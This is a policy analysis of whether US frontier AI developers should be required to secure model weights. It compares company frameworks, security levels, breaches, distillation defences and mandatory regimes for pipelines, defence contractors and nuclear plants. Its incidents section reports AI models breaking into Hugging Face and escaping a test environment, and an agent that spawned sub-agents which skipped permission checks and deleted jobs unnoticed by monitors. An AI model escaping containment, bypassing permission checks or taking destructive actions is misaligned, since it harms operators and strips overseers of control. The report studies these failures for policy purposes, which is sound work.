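- Google DeepMind described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.
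- Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, and would then press the US government to regulate.

These clauses cover safeguards in general, and no developer is publicly known to have used one to reduce protection of its weights. But they show that the companies expect competition to matter.

OpenAI went further in March 2025, recommending that the government implement and keep up to date "cybersecurity, model weight security, and personnel security controls," according to an article that The Greek Courier (2025) reposted in December. A company that fears being the only one to pay for security has good reason to want the same controls for everyone, but a request for federal controls is not necessarily a request for penalties.

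### What the developers say about their own defences

The critics assume that developers are badly protected, which can be partly checked against the companies' own statements. For Meta and xAI, the best sources are the risk frameworks each published in 2025.

| Developer | Public statement of its level or target | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The ASL-3 standard, in force since May 2025, against most attackers | Nation-states with new methods, and sophisticated insiders |
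| OpenAI | A "High" standard made up of general themes, with a stricter "Critical" one to follow | Which attackers the standard should stop |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 aligned with SL2; SL2 to SL4 recommended as abilities grow | When and how it would reach SL3 or SL4 |
| Meta | For its most dangerous models, protection against theft as far as feasible and commercially practicable | A security level |
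| xAI | Enough protection to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state | States |

The figure for Gemini 2.5 comes from Google's own description of the model, quoted in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. SL2 does not cover attacks by criminal gangs. Nevo found it too weak because DeepMind planned the same level for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

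Anthropic has weakened more of its public promises than the others, partly because it made more of them. Its ASL-3 standard at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's published version history. Around the time the standard took effect, Anthropic widened the exclusion to insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. AI Lab Watch called the change dubious, since an attacker who takes over such an employee's account gains the same access. It suspected that Anthropic could not meet the old wording.

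A larger change came in February 2026. Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explains that the old policy required specific security measures at each level of ability and included a commitment to pause. The new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives two reasons for the change. Washington had turned towards competitiveness, and Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher levels alone, since RAND had called robust protection against states "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Zvi's critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the new security targets are public goals rather than commitments.

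Anthropic reports on those goals in some detail, and its record is mixed. One project was to build a small prototype of its research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and strict physical controls, and to measure how much this slowed the work. According to *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October Anthropic (2026) reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built the prototype, had done little on the physical controls, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Its broad programme to harden internal systems was due in July 2027, but in the same roadmap Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate large research teams by early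 2027.

Outside assessments of the companies' security mostly agree. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers at roughly SL3 in June 2026, and the *Financial Times* put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former Anthropic security employee placed most developers at SL2 to SL3 and estimated that reaching SL5 could take five years of research. AI Lab Watch judged OpenAI's written standard to be SL2 or slightly better.

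None of these graders published an inspection of a company's systems with a score for each defence. AI Lab Watch based its grades on companies' policies, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* does not explain its grade. A company's security could be somewhat better than its policy, or worse if the company does not follow the policy. There is much stronger evidence that no developer can reliably stop a determined state, because Anthropic stated in its August 2026 report that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could do this.

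Some critics claim more than this. *Lock Down the Labs*, an influential early essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that the companies could barely keep out amateurs. That is hard to reconcile with the controls that Anthropic now lists. Arnold relied on an April 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and a way to work out a small model's architecture from its hardware's power use. Sabotage is a serious threat, but it is different from theft, and an architecture is worth far less than the weights.

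### Thefts, leaks and break-ins

No public report from 2025 or 2026 describes the theft of a leading developer's private weights. Most of the publicly reported security incidents were in 2026, and they involved other ways of gaining access to a company or its models.

| When | What happened | Private weights |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic misconfigured a publishing system and revealed Mythos Preview early, then exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code by mistake | Not involved |
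| April 2026 | Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a supplier | Not taken, according to Anthropic |
| 2026 | Hackers allegedly took about four terabytes from Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models | No report that they were |
| July 2026 | Models that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face | No report that they were |
| 2026 | Researchers from the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI | No report that they were |

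In the most telling case, in April, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a shared platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The models were accessible this way for several weeks, including Mythos Preview for about two. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and ended it within 90 minutes. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which probably describes the same episode, reports that the outsiders used information from the Mercor breach. Anthropic could cut them off because they could use the model but not copy its weights. If they had copied the weights, they would still have the model.

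Both sides can cite this case. The weights stayed safe while other defences failed, which suggests that developers guard them more carefully than their other assets. But the company did not notice for weeks, and a competent spy would leave nothing to tip it off. Suppliers were also the weak point more than once. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced three break-ins by its own models to a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment. A security rule that bound only developers would not have covered these suppliers.

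AI agents are a newer danger inside the company. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that an AI agent system escaped its test environment and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Anthropic disclosed a quieter case in its August report, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. No monitor caught this, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. An agent that copied files instead of deleting them might have gone unnoticed, although Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked it.

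No theft may be known partly because companies have no duty to report one. KQED noted after the summer's incidents that no mandatory disclosure regime covered such failures, so silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not mean that nothing had happened to them. Google and Meta later confirmed incidents. Members of Congress had to ask about incidents by letter. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about its incidents, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic supports wider reporting. In its June 2026 Advanced AI Framework, it recommended that the unauthorised removal of weights count as a critical safety incident even without further harm, which would close the gap in California's law (Anthropic, 2026).

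### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training a rival model on another model's answers, uses the same access that every customer has. Even perfect security for the weights would not prevent it, because the developer sells those answers.

Bandwidth limits would do little to stop distillation, because the transcripts are small. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields about 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the copying model clearly better at dangerous tasks such as hacking. If each transcript held 100 kilobytes of text, 10,000 of them would come to one gigabyte. At one megabit per second, stealing a two-terabyte model would take about half a year, but sending the transcripts would take a little over two hours. Defences against distillation therefore have to change what customers see or who the customers are.

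According to rud.is, Anthropic shows summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. A smaller model also rewrites many of the notes that the main model produces between steps of a task, so that someone trying to copy the main model learns less from them. To test these defences, Anthropic trained models on transcripts from its own service. The defences clearly reduced the gains in programming and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. At the time of the report, they covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

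Brundage disputes the view that there is little point in guarding weights if rivals can distil a model, because distilled copies have tended to fall short of the originals and an attacker will sometimes want the weights themselves. Models that outsiders cannot use are also hard to distil, so guarding weights helps most with unreleased models, which are of greatest concern to The Cipher Brief. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more attractive by comparison as it checks its customers more closely and closes other routes such as distillation.

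The government has treated distillation mainly as foreign misconduct. Just Security argued in 2026 that the companies' technical defences would not deter Chinese developers, and called for sanctioning those developers and adding them to BIS's blacklist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats this as a trade complaint and argues that officials should support it with evidence of unfair prices and harm to American companies. Sanctions might discourage copying, but they would not make any American developer secure its weights, so counting action on distillation as progress against theft would be a mistake.

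### What the withdrawn rules would have changed

Of the critics' four claims, the best supported is that testing does not guard a model. CAISI has never publicly examined how a company stores its weights. Rosen and Covino add that its agreements appear to cover only models that companies mean to release, so testers may never see the most powerful internal ones. The claim that companies spend too little on security has the weakest support because figures are lacking. The claims about the harm from a theft and the penalty for going first fall in between. Tests support the claim about harm, and the companies' own policies support the claim about the penalty, but no confirmed case supports either.

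The security gap existed before the rules were withdrawn, and the Biden administration had not closed it when it left office in January 2025. Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer in California, who copies a frontier model from a company server onto a drive. Under Biden's reporting duty, the company would have described its controls to BIS, but that would not have made them any stronger. The export licence set storage conditions only for weights abroad, and a spy would not have applied for a licence. The lease terms would have helped only if the server stood on federal land.

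The withdrawal did remove the security conditions for weights in foreign data centres, which would have mattered more as companies built more of them abroad. The Cipher Brief called for the new administration to work with industry on similar requirements. The withdrawal also made it less likely that reports to BIS would lead to a domestic standard.

Critics of the current system disagree about whether it needs a mandate. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, agreed that AI companies could not protect their weights from China, yet welcomed the plan's emphasis on security. Rosen and Covino want the NSA to offer developers voluntary help with detecting threats. The Cipher Brief asked for voluntary domestic guidelines. Nevo wants the government to pay for the tools and secure buildings that SL5 requires, and decide later whether to require their use. Arnold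 is the most willing to impose requirements. He would put the most dangerous models under rules close to the military's, with government audits of data centres and government vetting and clearance of staff. Brundage considers security clearances for everyone at these companies unworkable because the companies depend on so many people who are not American citizens.

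## Would a mandate burden developers?

Defenders of the 2025 shift argue that a binding rule would cost more than it achieved, and seldom claim that developers' weights are safe. Nobody can measure that cost directly, because no US rule has required developers to secure frontier weights held in the United States. The evidence comes from official estimates for the withdrawn rules, companies' requests, and industries in which the government replaced voluntary security with binding rules.

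Many of the defenders also objected to rules on other subjects. Lutnick complained about censorship. In September 2025, two months after Trump revoked the last of Biden's security terms, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025), which Kratsios heads, asked the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Sacks, the president's AI adviser at the time, said in May 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule had restricted the spread of American technology, and the chip makers who agreed with him mainly wanted to sell chips abroad. Some of these complaints apply to a rule on guarding weights better than others.

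### What security would cost

Officials have estimated the cost of three binding regimes that bear on the question.

| Regime | Official estimate | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| BIS reporting rule, proposed in 2024 | 5,000 hours a year for all companies together | Any security improvements that followed |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | About 800 extra filings | Securing data centres abroad |
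| Pentagon certification of contractors | A little over $100,000 for an outside assessment every three years | The security measures, which contractors already owed |

The reporting rule's paperwork was light for companies of this size. At an assumed $200 an hour, 5,000 hours of it would cost the whole industry $1 million a year. In the Federal Register, BIS described every company likely to be covered as a "well-resourced" technology company and certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses.

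Delaying a release can cost a developer much more than paperwork does. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law noted that cutting early government access from 90 days to 30 in the June 2026 order may have reduced the burden on developers. But that burden comes from testing models before release, which the voluntary system kept. A rule on storing weights would not delay each release once the defences were in place.

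All three estimates omit the main expense, the security itself. No developer or agency appears to have published what SL4 or SL5 would cost. The public evidence is mostly about time, such as the estimate of five years of research for SL5. Anthropic does not appear to have published how much its isolated prototype slowed research, which would be the best evidence available on this question.

The burden would depend heavily on the security level (SL) a mandate required. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, and a developer could comply with an SL5 mandate today only by taking its best models offline. An SL3 mandate would require little of Anthropic beyond what it already claims to do, but it would require more of Google DeepMind.

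The effect on hiring depends on how many people a rule covers. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees and 50 of them can copy the weights. Vetting those 50 would be an inconvenience, but requiring clearances for all 3,000 would exclude many foreign researchers. Brundage considers the broader requirement unworkable for that reason. BIS's conditions for data centres abroad roughly followed the narrower approach.

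Defenders also say that compliance favours the largest firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue. This is a serious problem in defence contracting, where most of the affected companies are small. The objection is weaker for frontier models, because training one already costs a great deal. BIS expected its reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies. A rule could still hurt a younger laboratory that has raised a lot of money but has little revenue.

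The voluntary system has a similar problem, because only a few large companies have seen the White House's testing framework. In *Cato's Londoño* (2026), an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, called the framework "allegedly voluntary and invite-only" and asked how the public would know whether the models were safe.

### Whether officials could write and check good rules

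In July 2025 the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* praised the White House for treating cybersecurity as more than "a mere compliance exercise" and called for "flexible, risk-based solutions". The worry is that companies will keep following an official checklist after attackers have changed their methods.

AI policy ages quickly. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in a report that a House task force on AI had published less than two years earlier, Duball reports. The computing threshold of 10^26 operations would cover more models each year if nobody raised it.

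Officials can write rules that adjust as models change. BIS tied its strictest limit on connections to the time a thief would need to copy the whole model, so the limit would have risen and fallen with the model's file size. A rule naming a particular product or encryption method could be out of date before it took effect.

The complaint that the government lacks expertise is stronger, and Trump repeated it when he announced the September accord. CAISI is small, and other agencies have been even more understaffed. The Government Accountability Office found that the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) pipeline security branch had one full-time employee in 2014.

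But Trump was talking about how complicated the models are, and an inspector can check weight security without understanding why a model gives a particular answer. The inspector has to find out where the copies are, who can reach them and how fast data can leave. The NSA and the Defense Department have long experience with such questions. The government can also rely on outside assessors, as BIS planned to do for data centres abroad. The six companies that signed the accord promised to hire outsiders to assess their controls, so they evidently think outsiders can do useful work.

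### Would controls push allies towards China?

The chip makers and Sacks relied most on the argument that other countries will buy from China if the United States makes its technology hard to get. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the same case in February 2025 about countries in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the National Law Review, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule despite warnings from many in the technology industry that it would harm American companies. The rule's official record (BIS, 2025) lists 67 public comments by mid-May.

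Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* collects reactions to the rule's end that month. Nvidia said revoking it would let America lead "the next industrial revolution". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators he preferred "winning diffusion" to stopping it, but added that this did not mean having no guardrails. Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, asked for simple rules that would let allies protect American technology while using it.

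Su's and Altman's requests are both compatible with security conditions. The limits on chips would also have been the main factor driving customers away. In the middle tier, the licence for weights would have affected only companies that wanted their own copy of a closed frontier model, which developers rarely provide. The argument that a mandate would burden developers would be stronger if more governments insisted on running leading models on their own companies' servers, because they could use strong Chinese open models instead.

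SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) reports that more than 25 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter in July urging Washington not to restrict open models. A security rule for closed weights would not conflict with that request.

The government's decision in June 2026 to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models probably worried allies more than the licence for weights would have. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls the measure a "kill switch" and argues that officials who can issue arbitrary enforcement letters will ignore any framework Congress writes. The decision also burdened developers more than any of the withdrawn rules had, and there was no published standard that Anthropic could have met to prevent it.

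### Do companies share more without the threat of punishment?

Kelly and Lutnick, who ran government testing policy under different presidents, both expected companies to cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI's quick repair of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent supports this view, since a company expecting a fine might have consulted its lawyers first.

Companies have also asked the government for more security help. In its March 2025 submission for the AI Action Plan, Anthropic requested channels for sharing threat intelligence, faster security clearances for industry staff, and new security standards for AI infrastructure. OpenAI asked for controls on weight security and personnel that month. Both wanted information and support that only the government can provide.

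Companies can also keep breaches quiet more easily when they have no duty to report them. OpenAI did not tell the public about its 2023 forum breach. After hackers attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the acting head of CISA told senators that the company had not contacted his agency directly and that he had learned of the attack from the FBI.

Aviation has binding safety rules but still encourages people to report their own mistakes. American pilots who break a rule by accident can report it to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if they do so within ten days. A similar arrangement for AI developers could require minimum security while protecting a company that promptly reports a break-in.

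### Pipelines, defence contractors and nuclear plants

Before 2021, TSA relied on voluntary guidelines for pipeline security, although it could legally impose requirements. Colonial Pipeline had put off a voluntary TSA security review, citing the pandemic and an office move. In May 2021, criminals used a stolen password to enter its network through an old remote-access account that lacked multifactor login, one of the measures RAND lists at SL1. Colonial shut down its pipeline, which carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel, for about five days and paid a ransom of roughly $4.4 million.

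Three weeks after the attack, TSA ordered the operators of the most important pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. A second order in July required specific defences. Operators complained that it was too rigid for industrial equipment, and in 2022 TSA rewrote it to set goals and let each operator propose its own way of meeting them, subject to approval. TSA also extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours. It proposed a permanent rule in November 2024.

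The pipeline case supports both sides. The voluntary guidelines had not secured a vital company against a simple attack. The first binding requirements were clumsy, as defenders of the 2025 shift would predict, but TSA needed only a year to fix them. No comparable shutdown appears to have happened since, but such attacks were also rare before 2021, so this is weak evidence that the orders worked.

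Model weights differ from pipelines in two ways. TSA could act within weeks because Congress had already given it the power, whereas no agency has clear authority to set security standards for weights inside the United States. Drivers also noticed the Colonial attack when petrol stations ran dry, while a foreign intelligence service would try to hide a theft of weights. Waiting for a visible disaster before writing rules is therefore a worse strategy for AI than for pipelines.

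From the end of 2017, Pentagon contracts required companies that held sensitive but unclassified military information to follow 110 NIST security requirements, but the companies vouched for their own compliance without independent checks. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited a sample of these contractors and found that they did not consistently follow the requirements, including multifactor login. In response, the Pentagon announced in 2020 the certification programme that Congress later named as a model for protecting AI. It simplified the programme in 2021 after small suppliers objected, and started putting it into contracts only in November 2025.

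The Pentagon's experience gives defenders of voluntary security reasons to worry about a mandate. Its certification requirement for contractors took nearly six years to introduce. When the requirement began, fewer than 100 firms were approved to certify tens of thousands of contractors. The Pentagon was also still using the 2020 version of NIST's list of security requirements, which NIST had replaced in 2024. Most of these problems come from the number of contractors. A rule for frontier models would cover perhaps a dozen companies, and a small team of assessors could visit all of them every year.

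The inspector general found that even contractors with a legal duty to protect the Pentagon's files had overstated or neglected their security when nobody checked. This is harder for defenders of the voluntary approach to explain away. However, developers have more reason to protect model weights, which are their own property, than contractors have to protect someone else's files.

Nuclear power plants, to which Arnold compared AI companies, have the strictest regime of the three. The industry adopted a voluntary cybersecurity programme in the mid-2000s, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made cybersecurity plans compulsory in 2009. Plants put the most important measures in place by the end of 2012 and finished the rest around 2017. The commission stages mock armed attacks on each site at least every three years, and it recovers most of its budget from the industry in fees.

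The nuclear security regime shows that a few large, wealthy operators can function under intrusive inspection. But reactors change slowly, and some plant owners could recover security costs through regulated electricity prices. If an AI company took eight years to finish its security programme, the models it set out to protect would be obsolete.

The commission's rules also exempt plant operators from defending against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", which includes foreign governments. Defending against states is the government's job. To meet RAND's SL5, and to some extent SL4, a private company would have to withstand the attackers that nuclear operators may leave to the armed forces. This is a good reason for a mandate to stop around SL3 unless the government provides, or pays for, the rest. Nevo's proposal that the government first fund the tools and buildings for SL5 fits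 this division of labour.

### Judgments of the September 2026 accord

The accord is the latest test of whether self-policing can replace a mandate, and outsiders judged it mostly by who controls the checks. Wheeler (2026), a former telecommunications regulator, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal, who runs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported that the signing came amid growing calls for tighter guardrails.

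Londono was more favourable, treating the accord as a step towards a standard of self-regulation, though one that left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The companies said they could be trusted to balance innovation and safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If he is right, the case against a mandate is much weaker, because a rule requiring what companies already do would hardly slow them down. Critics who say competition makes developers skimp on security and defenders who say security would slow research both assume there is a conflict.

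Wheeler's criticism applies especially to weights, because a company that does not want to pay for hardware limits on outgoing data will have a say in whether auditors check for them.

### Between a mandate and a pledge

Several proposals would add some legal force without a general mandate. Wildeford wrote *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* from the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Wildeford called voluntary commitments a better place to start than people might think, but expected stronger measures to become necessary soon. Around that time, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI published safety frameworks, which any later rule could build on.

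Some companies want federal law too. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined it provision by provision. At that month's G7 summit, AI executives proposed sharing oversight with governments through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. The other Brookings article would limit federal standards to AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Weight theft is not on that list, though it could worsen the first two.

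The government could use federal contracts to require a security level such as SL3 from any developer that sells to it. The 2026 defence act already requires the Pentagon to develop security terms for the AI it buys. Developers can decline a contract, and its price can cover some of the cost of security, which partly addresses the complaint about burden. But the terms would not bind companies without federal customers, and they would achieve little unless they explicitly covered commercial copies of the model.

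A company that met a recognised security standard could get some protection from lawsuits after a breach. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses that follow an accepted framework, such as NIST's, a defence against certain claims over stolen personal data. Developers have reason to want something similar. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" about its chatbot.

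This would probably work less well for theft of weights than for other security failures. If a foreign state used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital might never learn which model the attackers had used, so the developer would have little fear of a lawsuit and little reason to pay for protection from one. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a company that made a false safety claim could still be liable after the government had approved its model, a question Londono raised about the testing framework. A sensible law would withhold the protection from companies that misstate their security.

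The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, so it could enforce companies' public promises without a new law. Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* argued that the 2023 pledges would generate evidence for FTC oversight. But the pledge on weights is so vague that the FTC would struggle to prove a company had broken it. In September 2026, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball noted that he left out the FTC.

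Intelligence agencies know better than CAISI how foreign intelligence services work. At a developer's request, they could try to steal its weights and tell only the developer how they did it. Trump's June 2026 memorandum already provides for similar joint exercises. But the companies with the most to hide can refuse, or keep postponing as Colonial did. Publishing the date of each company's last test, without the results, would let customers and Congress see which companies had never agreed to one.
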